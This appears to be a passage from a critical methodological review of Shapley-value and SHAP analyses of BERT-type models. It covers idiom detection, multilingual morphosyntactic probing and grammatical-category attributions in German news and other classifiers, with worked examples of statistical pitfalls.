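The comparison also favours the Shapley values. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues reused values they had computed on test sentences from all 26 expressions, so an expression's value already reflects how much it helps with the expressions that the selection test later holds out. For example, "blow whistle" may rank first partly because it helps with "hit wall", and its success on "hit wall" then counts as evidence for the ranking. Topic similarity also uses the held-out sentences, but not their labels. Fixedness uses neither, because it comes from general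 corpus counts, so this overlap does not inflate its lead over random order.

A fair test would recompute the Shapley values within each division, using only the expressions available for training. With 20 expressions and the article's four training runs per expression and fold, that takes 400 runs per division, or 20,000 for all 50. At two minutes per run, the full test would take about four weeks on a laptop.

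A researcher could use much less computation by training one classifier on each expression, which takes 26 runs, and recording its AUC on each of the other expressions separately. For any division, the researcher could then rank the training expressions by how well their classifiers do on one another, without looking at the held-out expressions. This would also show whether selection requires Shapley values. The selection test did not include a ranking by solo AUC, and six of the seven expressions with the highest Shapley values are also among the seven with the highest solo AUC.

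### Why fixedness can select better than topic similarity

Fixedness has a lower correlation with the Shapley values than topic similarity does, but selecting expressions by fixedness produced better training sets. In the published values, if all 26 expressions are available, the top $k$ by topic similarity have a higher total Shapley value than the top $k$ by fixedness for every $k$ from one to seven. This doesn't support the explanation that topic similarity ranks weak expressions first and gets its correlation from the rest.

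The missing fixedness scores might explain the result. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues don't report where they placed "blow whistle" and "take root" in the fixedness order. If they put the unscored expressions first, this criterion would have started with the study's most valuable expression whenever it was available. The result could also be due to chance, since the two areas differ by only about 0.007 in AUC per value of $k$.

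The expressions with high fixedness may also complement one another better. Adding up Shapley values does not account for this, and later theoretical work on data selection has shown that the omission can be serious.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* has an example that is easy to adapt to idioms. Suppose the test sentences come equally from three topics, and the score is the share of topics that the classifier can handle. In one case, expressions a, b and c each teach a different topic. In another, a and b teach the same two topics, and c teaches the third.

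| Training data | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each teaches a different topic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| a and b teach the same two topics | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three expressions have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. Choosing two of them requires knowing that a and b overlap in the second case, which the Shapley values don't show. The paper proves more generally that, for any list of Shapley values and any two different training sets, either set can be the better one, depending on the scores. Without further assumptions about the scores, no rule based on the values alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

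Real scores are not arbitrary, and according to the same paper, Shapley values select well when the data contain clearly good and clearly bad examples, so that replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score. In experiments with logistic regression on correctly labeled data, sets chosen by Shapley value were about as good as the average random set. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, the chosen sets came close to or surpassed the best of 50,000 random ones.

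The idiom data are probably somewhere in between. A few expressions, such as "see star" and "lose head", are plainly poor training material, and a ranking that puts them last should beat random order. Among the good expressions, overlap matters more. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Shapley as a short-sighted linear approximation to the problem of choosing examples one after another. It links the method's failures to curvature, which is high when an example adds much less to a large set than to a small one. Curvature is high for idioms because the classifier learns much the same things from different expressions.

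A researcher can check in advance whether the ranking is likely to work. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* suggests fitting an increasing function of a sum of weights, $g\bigl(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\bigr)$, to the scores already computed for the Shapley estimates. In the paper's experiments, Shapley values selected data better when this function predicted the scores more accurately. The idiom study already scored at least several hundred combinations, so this check would need no further training.

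*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH. It computes a separate Shapley value for each validation example, or for a group of similar ones, and then looks for a training set that does well on all of them. It passes the total for each example through a function that flattens out, so further improvement on an example counts for little once the chosen data handle it well. For idioms, one could compute 26 values per training expression, one for each test expression. A researcher could then see which test expressions "blow whistle" helps with and check whether they share its topics or its syntax. This would address the linguistic question more directly than a correlation with a single average.

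### Training on one topic and testing on others

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher later took a more direct approach, without Shapley values. Their topic-aware probing uses LSI to sort the sentences into topics, trains a classifier on sentences from one topic, and tests it on both new sentences from that topic and sentences from the others. If the classifier relies on topic, it should do worse on the other topics. They repeated this with ten topic models of 5 to 50 topics each and averaged the results.

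For the idiom task, they used 2,566 sentences covering all 53 expressions. Their control task was bigram shift, which is detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. Swapping words doesn't change the topic. They compared BERT with GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on how often words occur near each other. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

| Sentence vectors | Idioms, seen topic | Idioms, unseen topics | Difference | Bigram shift, seen topic |
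|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.008 | 0.498 |
| GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.118 | 0.509 |
| BERT, first layer | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.098 | 0.533 |
| BERT, third layer | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.114 | 0.862 |
| BERT, eighth layer | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.090 | 0.944 |

The article counts layers from 0, so the eighth layer is its layer 7. On bigram shift, the difference between seen and unseen topics was at most 0.026 for all vectors, so a new topic does not by itself make the classifier much worse. On idioms, the difference was at least 0.088 for every layer of BERT. This comparison is much better evidence that topic matters than a correlation across 26 expressions, because Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher changed the topics in the training data.

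They conclude that BERT relies mainly on topic to identify idioms. In the 2022 study, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues had attributed its success to a combination of topic, syntax and other information.

The newer figures fit a combination better. BERT's lead over GloVe in AUC grows from 0.086 on seen topics to 0.114 on unseen ones, whereas it should shrink if BERT were ahead mainly because it represents topics better. The AUC of BERT's eighth layer is 0.361 above chance on seen topics and 0.271 above on unseen ones, so it keeps about three quarters of its advantage, compared with 57% for GloVe. AUC does not divide neatly into a topic part and a remainder, but it is hard to call topic the primary basis when most of the performance remains without a familiar topic.

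Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also compared ten tasks and found that BERT tends to do better on those where topic helps more. The correlation is 0.28, which is not significant, since with ten tasks it would have to exceed about 0.63. Bigram shift is an exception to the trend. Topic is useless for it, but BERT still reaches 0.94.

### What the gap between topics includes

Part of the drop on unseen topics may come from unfamiliar expressions. Sentences with the same expression tend to fall into the same topics, especially when the use is literal. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if sentences are spread evenly over the topics and 0 if they are all in one. Idiomatic and literal sentences as a whole scored 0.85 and 0.81, but single expressions averaged only 0.39. A classifier trained on one topic has therefore seen few examples of many of the expressions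 that appear in other topics. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge this overlap, which means the gap of 0.090 could overstate the role of topic.

It could also understate it. LSI produced some topics with fewer than five idiomatic or fewer than five literal sentences, and the researchers merged these with other topics, preferably small ones. Up to 20 topics in a single model were this small. Merged topics contain unrelated sentences, which blurs the boundary between seen and unseen topics.

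Using GloVe as a measure of topic alone is also questionable. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher argue that GloVe contains little besides topic, since it does no better than random vectors on bigram shift. But they represent each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which stays the same when two words are swapped, so GloVe would fail this test whatever information its vectors contained. When they test whether it can predict if the main verb is in the past or present tense, GloVe has an AUC of 0.93 on seen topics and 0.87 on unseen ones. Its 0.657 on idioms from unseen topics could therefore come partly from grammatical words, such as the "on" that often follows "blow the whistle".

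That leaves open what BERT adds. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest that it may be syntax, since the later layers improve on both idioms and bigram shift. But the improvements come at different depths. Between the first and third layers, the AUC for bigram shift rises by 0.33, while the AUC for idioms from unseen topics rises by only 0.009. Most of the gain on idioms comes between the third and eighth layers, when BERT can already detect most swapped words, so sensitivity to local word order is not enough to explain it. The gain could come from more complex syntax or from how well the expression's meaning fits the rest of the sentence.

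Someone with the code could separate the effect of topic from that of expression by splitting the test sentences from unseen topics according to whether their expression also occurs in the training topic. If the AUC were just as low for expressions that do, the drop would be due to topic. If it recovered to nearly 0.86, the drop would be mostly due to a lack of training examples of the expression.

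## Word positions as players: where grammatical information sits in a sentence

The idiom study had to sample its coalitions and could link the values to grammar only through correlations. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* avoids both problems. Ács and colleagues trained probes to predict a grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, then divided the probes' accuracy among nine positions in and around that word. Nine players form only 512 coalitions, so the researchers could score them all and calculate the Shapley values without sampling.

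### The tasks and the probe

Each task combines a language, a part of speech and one of four features: case, gender, number or tense. In the task for English verb tense, for example, the probe has to label the target word "read" as past in "I read your letter yesterday". The 247 tasks cover 42 languages and come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotations. Every task has 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences. No word is a target in both sets, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising targets.

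The researchers probed multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model with more training text and a larger vocabulary. They kept both models frozen. The probe is a network with one hidden layer, and its only input is a weighted sum of the vectors that the model's layers produce for one piece of the target word, nearly always the last. The probe never receives the other words' vectors, so if "yesterday" helps it, the model must already have mixed information about "yesterday" into the vector for "read".

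For comparison, the researchers trained a character LSTM, which reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the 2,000 training sentences. Its average accuracy was 85.0%, against 90.4% for multilingual BERT and 91.8% for XLM-RoBERTa. Always choosing the most common label gives 41.0%.

### A new probe for every coalition

The nine players are the target, each of the three words before it, each of the three words after it, all the words further left as a group, and all the words further right as a group. "Left" means earlier in the sentence, even in Arabic and Hebrew. To remove a player, the researchers replaced each of its words with a mask token.

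They also retrained the probe for each coalition. The article's section on Shapley values doesn't mention this, but its appendix reports that training stopped after 22 passes through the data on average. About 379,000 of the study's 460,000 experiments were Shapley runs (3 models × 247 tasks × 512 coalitions), so that average must mostly describe them. *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models* (Ács, 2025) confirms that the method masks part of the sentence and retrains the probe on the result.

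The worth of a coalition is the accuracy that a new probe can reach when the model receives only the word positions in that coalition. Because each coalition gets a new probe, the values don't show which words a particular trained probe relies on.

The Shapley values are calculated exactly from the 512 measured accuracies, but those accuracies contain chance variation, since the researchers trained each probe only once. Each Shapley value averages over many accuracies, so if their random errors are independent and equally large, its standard deviation is only about 0.24 times that of a single accuracy. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from having just 200 test sentences, because every coalition is tested on the same ones.

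Exact calculation was still slow, and the experiments took about 38 days in total on one graphics processor. Ács calls the amount of computation required a serious limitation for wider use.

### How accuracy becomes worth

The researchers rescaled accuracy so that the empty coalition has a worth of 0 and the full sentence a worth of 100. If $\text{Acc}_S$ is the accuracy with only the positions in $S$ visible, the formula that does this is

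$$v(S) = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{Acc}_S - \text{Acc}_\varnothing}{\text{Acc}_N - \text{Acc}_\varnothing}$$

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 40% with everything masked, 90% with the full sentence and 75% with only some coalition unmasked. That coalition has a worth of 100 × (75 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 70.

The article prints the formula as 100 minus this expression. If $S$ is the set of visible positions, the printed formula gives 0 for the full sentence and 100 for the empty coalition, the reverse of what the text describes. It would also reverse the sign of every Shapley value, so the published values cannot come from that reading. The printed formula works if $S$ is the set of masked positions. Worth is then the accuracy lost by masking, and the Shapley values match those from the formula above, because masking words one by one goes through the same coalitions as revealing them in the opposite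 order.

The empty coalition is less of a problem here than in the idiom study. With every word masked, a retrained probe can do little except choose the most common label, and its measured accuracy is very close to that of always choosing that label.

Rescaling gives every task the same total, however much the probe learns. A value of 10 represents 5 percentage points of accuracy in the example above, but only 1.5 points if the full sentence improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. Rescaling therefore magnifies random errors more in difficult tasks, which count as much as easy ones in the averages.

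### The target and its context

| Model | Target | Left context | Right context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 58.9% | 24.3% | 16.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| Character LSTM | 79.0% | 15.7% | 5.3% |

The target word has the highest value in 219 of the 247 tasks. Words further from the target generally matter less. In XLM-RoBERTa, the two end players together receive 11.2%, although they contain at least 13 of the roughly 20 words in an average sentence. Verbs and common nouns depend less on context than adjectives and proper nouns do.

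These shares are much larger than the loss from masking one player in an otherwise complete sentence. When Ács and colleagues masked only the target and retrained the probe, multilingual BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 75.8%. This drop is about 30% of its lead over always guessing the most common label, or half the target's Shapley value. Context can often replace the target because the same feature shows up in several words. In "These dogs bark", all three words indicate that "dogs" is plural.

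The left context has a higher value than the right in 172 of the 247 tasks. Ács and colleagues report a p-value of 6.26 × 10⁻⁵ for a sign test, but 172 out of 247 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Either figure overstates the evidence, because the test treats the tasks as independent, and similar results in related languages such as Czech and Slovak are not separate confirmations. Slavic languages supply 79 of the tasks, and all Indo-European languages together supply 212.

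The researchers conclude that grammatical features spread forward more than backward, so that later words tend to adapt to earlier ones. But the direction of agreement cannot be inferred from the position of a clue. In "these dogs", the noun determines the number and "these" adapts to it, so the agreement runs backward. Yet "these" is a clue to the number of "dogs" and stands to its left, so it adds to the value of the left context.

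Punctuation could also contribute to the asymmetry. The treebanks count punctuation marks as words, and most sentences end with one, so positions to the right of the target will more often hold a full stop. Recomputing the values without punctuation, on sentences with at least three words on each side of the target, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

### Hindi case

Hindi has postpositions, which work like English prepositions but follow the noun. A noun before a postposition takes the oblique case. "Ghar" means "house" and "ghar mein" means "in the house". The noun looks the same in both, so a reader can identify the case only from "mein". In "bare ghar mein" ("in the big house"), the adjective is oblique too, and the postposition is two words after it.

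This rule predicts that the word right after the target has the highest value for noun case, and the second word after it has the highest value for adjective case. The results match both predictions, which makes the grammatical explanation more convincing than one fitted to a single pattern after the fact. Across all tasks, these two positions average only 10.4% and 2.9%.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the article gives two sets of figures without explaining the difference.

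| Hindi task | Most valuable position | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case of proper nouns | Next word | 72–73% | 64.9% |
| Case of adjectives | Second word after the target | 59% | 82% |

The first set also gives the proper noun itself a value of −12%. Ács repeats only this set in the dissertation.

A negative value means that revealing the target lowers the probe's accuracy on average. One possible reason is overfitting. The probe may learn from the training sentences that certain names tend to be oblique, which is no help with the different names in the test sentences. Here is an invented example with only two players:

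| Visible | Accuracy | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 |
| Name | 58% | −7.7 |
| Postposition | 90% | 115.4 |
| Both | 86% | 100 |

The name lowers the worth by 7.7 if it joins first and by 15.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, −11.5. The postposition gets 111.5. Because a position's share can exceed 100%, it is safer not to read these values as parts of a fixed amount of information.

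Ács and colleagues take the −12% to mean that not knowing the target is better than knowing it. That holds only on average over coalitions, so the Shapley value alone doesn't show whether masking the name in an otherwise complete sentence would help.

Other exceptions also have plausible explanations. For the case of German nouns, the preceding word has the highest value, and the article before a noun often shows its case when the noun's form does not. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the following word has the highest value, and it is usually the noun that the adjective describes.

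### Values of two players do not simply add up

Adding players $i$ and $j$ to a coalition does not generally improve it by exactly $\varphi(i) + \varphi(j)$, although Ács and colleagues write that it does. The efficiency axiom guarantees only that the Shapley values of all nine players sum to the worth of the full sentence, and the additivity axiom is about adding two scores, not two players.

Suppose every test sentence resembles "These dogs bark", and any one of the three words is enough to identify whether "dogs" is singular or plural. By symmetry, each word has a Shapley value of 33.3. Adding "these" and "dogs" to the empty coalition raises its worth by 100, although their values sum to 66.7, and adding them to a coalition that already contains "bark" does not raise its worth at all.

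The study's results also contradict the claim. If contributions were additive, the target would add an average of 58.9 to every coalition. It adds only about 30 when the whole context is visible, so it must add more than 58.9 to some smaller coalitions. The claim could hold for every coalition and every pair only if there were no interactions.

A Shapley value of 24.3% for the left context does not mean that masking that context would reduce the probe's gain by 24.3%. Masking the two words before the target lowered multilingual BERT's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, about 4% of the gain.

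### Facts about languages or facts about models?

To compare two sets of Shapley values, the researchers wrote them as fractions of 1 and added up the absolute differences over the nine positions. For the same task, the values for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa differ by 0.206 on average. A task's values differ from the mean over all tasks by 0.492 on average. The average gap between two randomly chosen tasks would be at least that large, so the choice of task affects the values more than the choice between these two models does.

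Grammatical case in Hindi proper nouns is furthest from the mean, with a distance of 1.971. This distance also supports the report of a negative value, because if all its values were zero or higher, the next word's average share of 10.4% would limit the distance to about 1.79.

Ács concludes from the agreement between models, including the character LSTM, that the values describe linguistic structure more than they describe the models. This is reasonable for the two pretrained models, but they have similar architectures and training, and the LSTM's values are much less like theirs. The averages in the table above imply that the LSTM's values differ from XLM-RoBERTa's by at least 0.49 per task on average, as much as a typical task differs from the mean. In all three models, the target matters most and the left context matters more than the right, but how much context matters varies between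 them.

Multiplying each model's average context share by its accuracy lead over always guessing the most common label gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy context adds. It adds about 20 percentage points for multilingual BERT, 23 for XLM-RoBERTa and 9 for the LSTM. The probe reads only the target word's vector, so the pretrained models must be putting a good deal of information from other words into that vector. A model that gave each word the same vector in every sentence would have context values of zero, whatever the grammar of the language.

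The high value of the Hindi postposition therefore supports the claims that this position in Hindi sentences contains a reliable clue to case and that XLM-RoBERTa encodes the clue in the noun's vector. It does not show that XLM-RoBERTa uses the clue to predict a masked word. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) demonstrates that the information a model encodes can differ from the information it uses. The high value also does not distinguish XLM-RoBERTa from multilingual BERT.

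Language is also a poorer basis for summarising the results than grammatical feature or part of speech. Tasks differ from the average for their language by 0.37, but from the average for their grammatical feature by only 0.25 and from that for their part of speech by 0.26. The comparison even favours the language averages, because each covers only about six tasks and so lies closer to them. "Case depends on context" is therefore a better starting generalisation than "German depends on context", although case itself varies greatly between languages such as Hindi and Hungarian. Hungarian marks case with suffixes on the noun, and masking the neighbouring words hardly affects case probes in its language family.

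## Adding up word attributions by grammatical category

Ács and colleagues chose players with a grammatical meaning before computing any values. Most studies of BERT classifiers compute a value for every word in a set of texts first, and only then sort the words into nouns, verbs, subjects and so on. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for the tokens of each text.
2. Join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, usually by adding their values.
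3. Label each word with its part of speech, case, syntactic role or some other category.
4. Combine the values of all words with the same label, or count how many of them have high values.
5. Compare the result with what the category's frequency would produce by chance.

### From tokens to words

TransSHAP makes the second step unnecessary because its players are whole words. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021) developed it in *BERT meets Shapley* because KernelSHAP takes a table of numbers as input, not text. TransSHAP splits the text into words and gives each word a number. KernelSHAP then replaces some of the words, and only afterwards does BERT's tokenizer split the altered text into pieces.

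TransSHAP replaces a missing word with a random one instead of a mask token. Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce ungrammatical or meaningless text, and they plan to restrict the substitutes by part of speech and context. Without such a restriction, the value of "the" may partly reflect the noun or verb that replaced it, which could distort the total for its grammatical category. Kokalj and colleagues evaluated only the method's plots, in a survey of 38 people, and did not test how accurate the values are.

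Studies that compute values for tokens usually give each token the grammatical label of the word it belongs to. *TPA* (2025), which uses a different attribution method to detect false statements by language models, does this and then averages over all tokens with the same label. This average depends on how the tokenizer splits words. A noun with a total value of 0.12 averages 0.03 per token if it is split into four tokens, but 0.12 if it is not split. In German, which has many long compound nouns, this could make nouns seem less important than they are. Adding up the values within each word first, then averaging over words, avoids the problem.

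### A German news classifier

Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, applied the procedure to 3,642 articles from the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung*, which they split into 6,674 chunks of about 500 tokens. The articles belong to a treebank, so most of the grammatical labels are reliable. They fine-tuned a German BERT to assign each chunk to one of eight topics. The model's average F1 score was 0.72, and its accuracy ranged from 0.59 for the environment to 0.90 for sport.

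They computed word values with TransSHAP and kept only correctly classified texts. From these, they selected the top 10% of words with positive values, 46,043 words in all. For each feature and topic, they then compared two proportions,

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{K}{N}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ selected words have the feature, as do $K$ of all $N$ words in that topic. If names made up 5% of the words in sports articles but 12% of the selected ones, for example, names would be over-represented. The table lists the main significant differences.

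| Feature | Over-represented in | Under-represented in |
|---|---|---|
| Names | All topics except environment | |
| Numerals | Politics, conflicts abroad, economy, crime | |
| Nouns in the nominative | Politics, conflicts abroad | |
| Nouns in the accusative | | Politics, conflicts abroad, miscellaneous |
| Verbs in the subjunctive | | Politics, miscellaneous, economy, crime |
| Relative clauses | | Most topics, but not economy |
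| Roots of dependency trees | All topics except sport and environment | |

The result for names is the most consistent, and it agrees with earlier findings for English. It also fits a classifier that recognises topics by their vocabulary, since the name of a football club is a good clue that an article is about sport. But dividing articles into chunks may have inflated the result. Beyer and Frassinelli don't say whether they kept all chunks of an article together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned from a person's name in a training chunk and then used that name to classify a test chunk from the same article.

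In German, the nominative marks the subject and the accusative usually marks the direct object. Many nouns have the same form in both cases, so Beyer and Frassinelli suggest that the classifier responds to the noun's role in the sentence. Their separate analysis of subjects supports this only in part. Subjects and nominative nouns are both over-represented in politics, but subjects are also over-represented in miscellaneous, and nominative nouns in conflicts abroad.

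A simpler explanation for the surplus of nominatives is that the classifier recognises words like "Regierung" (government) and ignores their grammatical role. Political news is largely about what governments and parties do, so the words for them are often subjects and therefore in the nominative. One could test this explanation by comparing the Shapley values of "Regierung" as subject and as object, and doing the same for other frequent nouns.

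For the subjunctive, Beyer and Frassinelli suggest that BERT treats rarer verb forms as less important. However, German newspapers use the subjunctive mainly for reported speech, often in forms of "be" and "have", such as "sei" and "habe". These verbs reveal little about the topic in any mood, so a fair comparison would again use the same verb in both moods.

The root of a dependency tree is the word that no other word governs, usually the main verb. Roots are over-represented, which is odd because verbs as a group showed no significant effect. Headlines and other sentences without a verb may partly explain this, since their root is often a noun or name.

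Beyer and Frassinelli also looked up pairs of highly valued nouns in GermaNet, a database of German word meanings, to find the narrowest concept that covers both. Seven of the 20 top-ranked concepts for sport were related to the topic, compared with five for culture and at most one for each of the other six topics. They conclude that classification is easier when a topic's words are close in meaning, but this conclusion is based on two topics and on their own judgement of which concepts are related.

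### What counts as chance

Excluding phrase types, the labels in the paper give nearly 500 combinations of a feature and a topic. If no feature mattered, about 24 would still be significant at the 5% level. Beyer and Frassinelli mention no correction for testing so many combinations. Names are significant in seven of the eight topics, which chance cannot plausibly explain, but isolated results, such as the shortage of first-person verbs in culture, deserve little confidence.

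Their test also treats every word as an independent observation. But an article about a trial in Hamburg may contain the word "Hamburg" ten times, and those repetitions are not independent evidence that names matter. Resampling whole articles instead of words would give more realistic intervals.

An attribution method can favour some kinds of words even if the classifier has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops with random labels. They recorded which token had the highest value in each sequence and measured how far the results were from an even distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. With SHAP, the distance was 0.09 for BERT and 0.03 for ModernBERT. When the sequences were made of 20 different punctuation marks instead, it was about 0.2 for both models.

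These preferences are modest, and they come from the trained models as well as from SHAP. But they show that a category's frequency in the corpus is not a neutral baseline. Researchers could get a better one by training the classifier on shuffled topic labels, rerunning the whole procedure, and seeing which categories are over-represented.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that different attribution methods favour different word classes, such as nouns or determiners, but often select words from the same phrase. Claims about phrases may therefore depend less on the choice of method than claims about parts of speech.

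### Pairs of related words

Beyer and Frassinelli's most striking figure concerns words that are linked in the dependency tree, such as a verb and its subject. Among the 46,043 selected words, 5,360 had a governing word that was also selected. If the selection were random, they calculate, the number would be about

$$\frac{46{,}043^2}{1{,}523{,}384} \approx 1{,}392$$

The denominator is the number of words in the corpus. They infer that the classifier considers words in small syntactic clusters.

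This baseline is too low because the selected words come only from correctly classified texts, but the denominator includes all texts. Overall accuracy is about 71% when each topic's accuracy is weighted by its share of the corpus. Limiting the denominator to the correctly classified 71% raises the expected number to about 1,950.

The probability that both words in a linked pair are selected rises further if the share of selected words varies between texts. Suppose the selection includes 1% of the words in half the texts and 5% in the other half. The average is 3%, so the formula would give a probability of 0.03² = 0.0009. The true probability is the average of 0.01² and 0.05², or 0.0013, which is 44% higher.

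The formula also does not account for the distance between words. Linked words are often neighbours, and neighbouring words may score high together because a passage is full of topical vocabulary. First names and surnames are also linked, and names are already over-represented. About 11.6% of the selected words have a selected governor. This should be compared with how often a selected word has another selected word at the same distance in the same text, with the same parts of speech but no dependency link. If that rate were also around 11.6%, the dependency link would have no additional effect.

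Even a surplus over this stricter baseline would show only that linked words tend to have high values, not that the classifier combines them. For example, two words can each add 0.2 to the probability of sport whether or not the other is present. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, instead measure interactions between pairs of words. Comparing interactions between linked and unlinked pairs at the same distance would test the syntactic clusters more directly.

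### Sum, mean or count

Nouns are common and negations are rare, so the way a researcher combines their Shapley values can affect which category seems more important. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier is applied to 100 words of film reviews. Five of the 30 nouns have a value of 0.08 each, and the other 25 have 0.008 each. The only two negations are the "not" in "not bad", with a value of +0.15, and the "not" in "not good", with −0.15.

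| Measure | Nouns | Negations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 30 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Sum of signed values | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Words in the top ten by absolute value | 5 | 2 |
| Share of the top ten divided by share of all words | 1.7 | 10 |

Nouns are twice as important as negations by the sum, but a negation is more than seven times as important as a noun by the mean. Negations seem not to matter at all by the signed sum, although they have the two largest effects in the data.

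The sum measures how much of the total attribution falls on a category, and it grows with the number of words. The mean measures how much a typical word of the category matters when it occurs, which is usually closer to what people mean when they ask whether a classifier is sensitive to negation. The ratio in the last row corresponds to Beyer and Frassinelli's comparison. It corrects for frequency but doesn't reflect how large the selected words' values are.

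Published rankings differ in the way the example would suggest. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) adds up contributions to sentence vectors and ranks nouns, verbs and proper nouns highest. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) averages attributions per word and ranks interjections first and adpositions (words such as "in" and "of") last. The two papers also use different models, texts and attribution methods, so the difference between summing and averaging may not be the cause. But interjections are rare in most texts, so they would be unlikely to rank first by sum.

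Means are unreliable for rare words, so *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, includes only tokens that occur at least ten times and in an average of at least five transcripts. It reports both the signed and the absolute mean, which together would have revealed the opposite effects of the two negations.

### What the selection leaves out

Keeping only the highest positive values favours categories whose values vary a lot. Suppose half of all names have a value of +0.1 and half −0.1, while every conjunction has +0.01. Names would fill the top of the list, although their average contribution to the correct topic is zero. Keeping only positive values also drops words that count against the correct topic, as "election" may in a sports article about the election of a club president, even if they nearly caused an error.

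Random error also matters here, because KernelSHAP's values are unstable for texts as long as these chunks. Beyer and Frassinelli don't report how many coalitions they sampled. If random error put many words into the top 10%, the selected words would look more like the corpus as a whole and real differences between categories would appear smaller, so a feature without a significant effect may still matter to the classifier.

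An analysis of only the positive values in correct predictions misses words that count against a wrong label. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compared two classifiers that label news sentences as biased or neutral. In sentences that one of them wrongly labelled as biased, several of the strongest words, including "said" and "could", had negative values. These words counted against the "biased" label, but the classifier still gave it an average probability of about 0.80.

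In the other classifier, evaluative words such as "dubious" dominated the correct detections of bias, while function words and words about time were more prominent in the false alarms. Ghosh takes this to mean that correct detections and false alarms have different linguistic causes. But there were only 12 false alarms, compared with 100 correct detections, and Ghosh took the top 100 words from each group. At 25 words per sentence, those 100 words are a third of all the words in the false alarms but only 4% of those in the correct detections. A selection that includes a third of the words is bound to include function words. Taking the same percentage of words from each group would avoid this.

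### A high value for nouns is not a representation of "noun"

The grammatical labels are used only after the classifier has made its predictions. Suppose a classifier had only a list of word weights, in which "goal" and "striker" count towards sport and "inflation" towards the economy. Its nouns would have high values even though it has no information about parts of speech, because nouns most often identify a topic.

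As a control, a researcher can train a logistic regression on word counts and apply the same procedure to it. If names and nominative nouns are over-represented there too, the finding reflects the vocabulary of the articles. Only a difference between the two classifiers would suggest that BERT's use of context matters, and even that difference could come from word meaning instead of grammar.

In *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, Reyes (2026) tried to remove topical clues instead. He fine-tuned one BERT on the original texts and another on the same texts with placeholders for names, dates and numbers. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 0.981 to 0.974. He then averaged the absolute SHAP values of words in four categories: nominalisations (nouns such as "globalization"), discourse markers, personal pronouns and interjections. In the first classifier, all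 four averages differed significantly between speeches and interviews. In the second, only the average for personal pronouns did (p = 0.026).

Reyes infers that the second classifier is less sensitive to these features. But his test measures only whether a category matters more in one kind of text than in the other, so a category that matters a great deal in both could show no difference. On his logarithmic scale, seven of the eight averages are higher for the second classifier. The joining step may also have failed, since the highest-valued tokens included "contra" and "ceptive", which no list of whole words would match.

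### Defining the units first

Another approach is to choose the linguistic units before computing values. Menzio, Fersini and Paris (2025), in *C-SHAP*, did this for US Federal Reserve sentences about the dollar. They compiled 492 financial expressions from a glossary and changed SHAP so that the words of an expression are always masked together. The classifier was FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial texts. One sentence, which FinBERT classified as positive, explained the dollar's strength partly by "widening interest rate differentials".

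| Word | Standard SHAP | C-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| widening | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| interest | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| rate | −0.006 | 0.012 |
| differentials | 0.067 | 0.018 |

Standard SHAP gives "interest" and "rate" values with opposite signs, which makes little sense for a fixed expression. C-SHAP gives them the same value. It also changes the values of the words around them, reducing that of "differentials" by almost three quarters. Treating "interest rate differentials" as the unit would produce a third set of values.

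Three financial experts compared the two methods on 75 sentences containing "interest rate" or "interest rates". The explanations were equivalent in 16 sentences. At least two experts preferred C-SHAP in 54 of the remaining 59, and all three did in 49. However, one of the two questions was whether "interest" and "rate" had attributions of the same direction and size, which C-SHAP guarantees by design. The experts also judged whether the explanations were sensible, but a sensible explanation can still be wrong about what FinBERT does.

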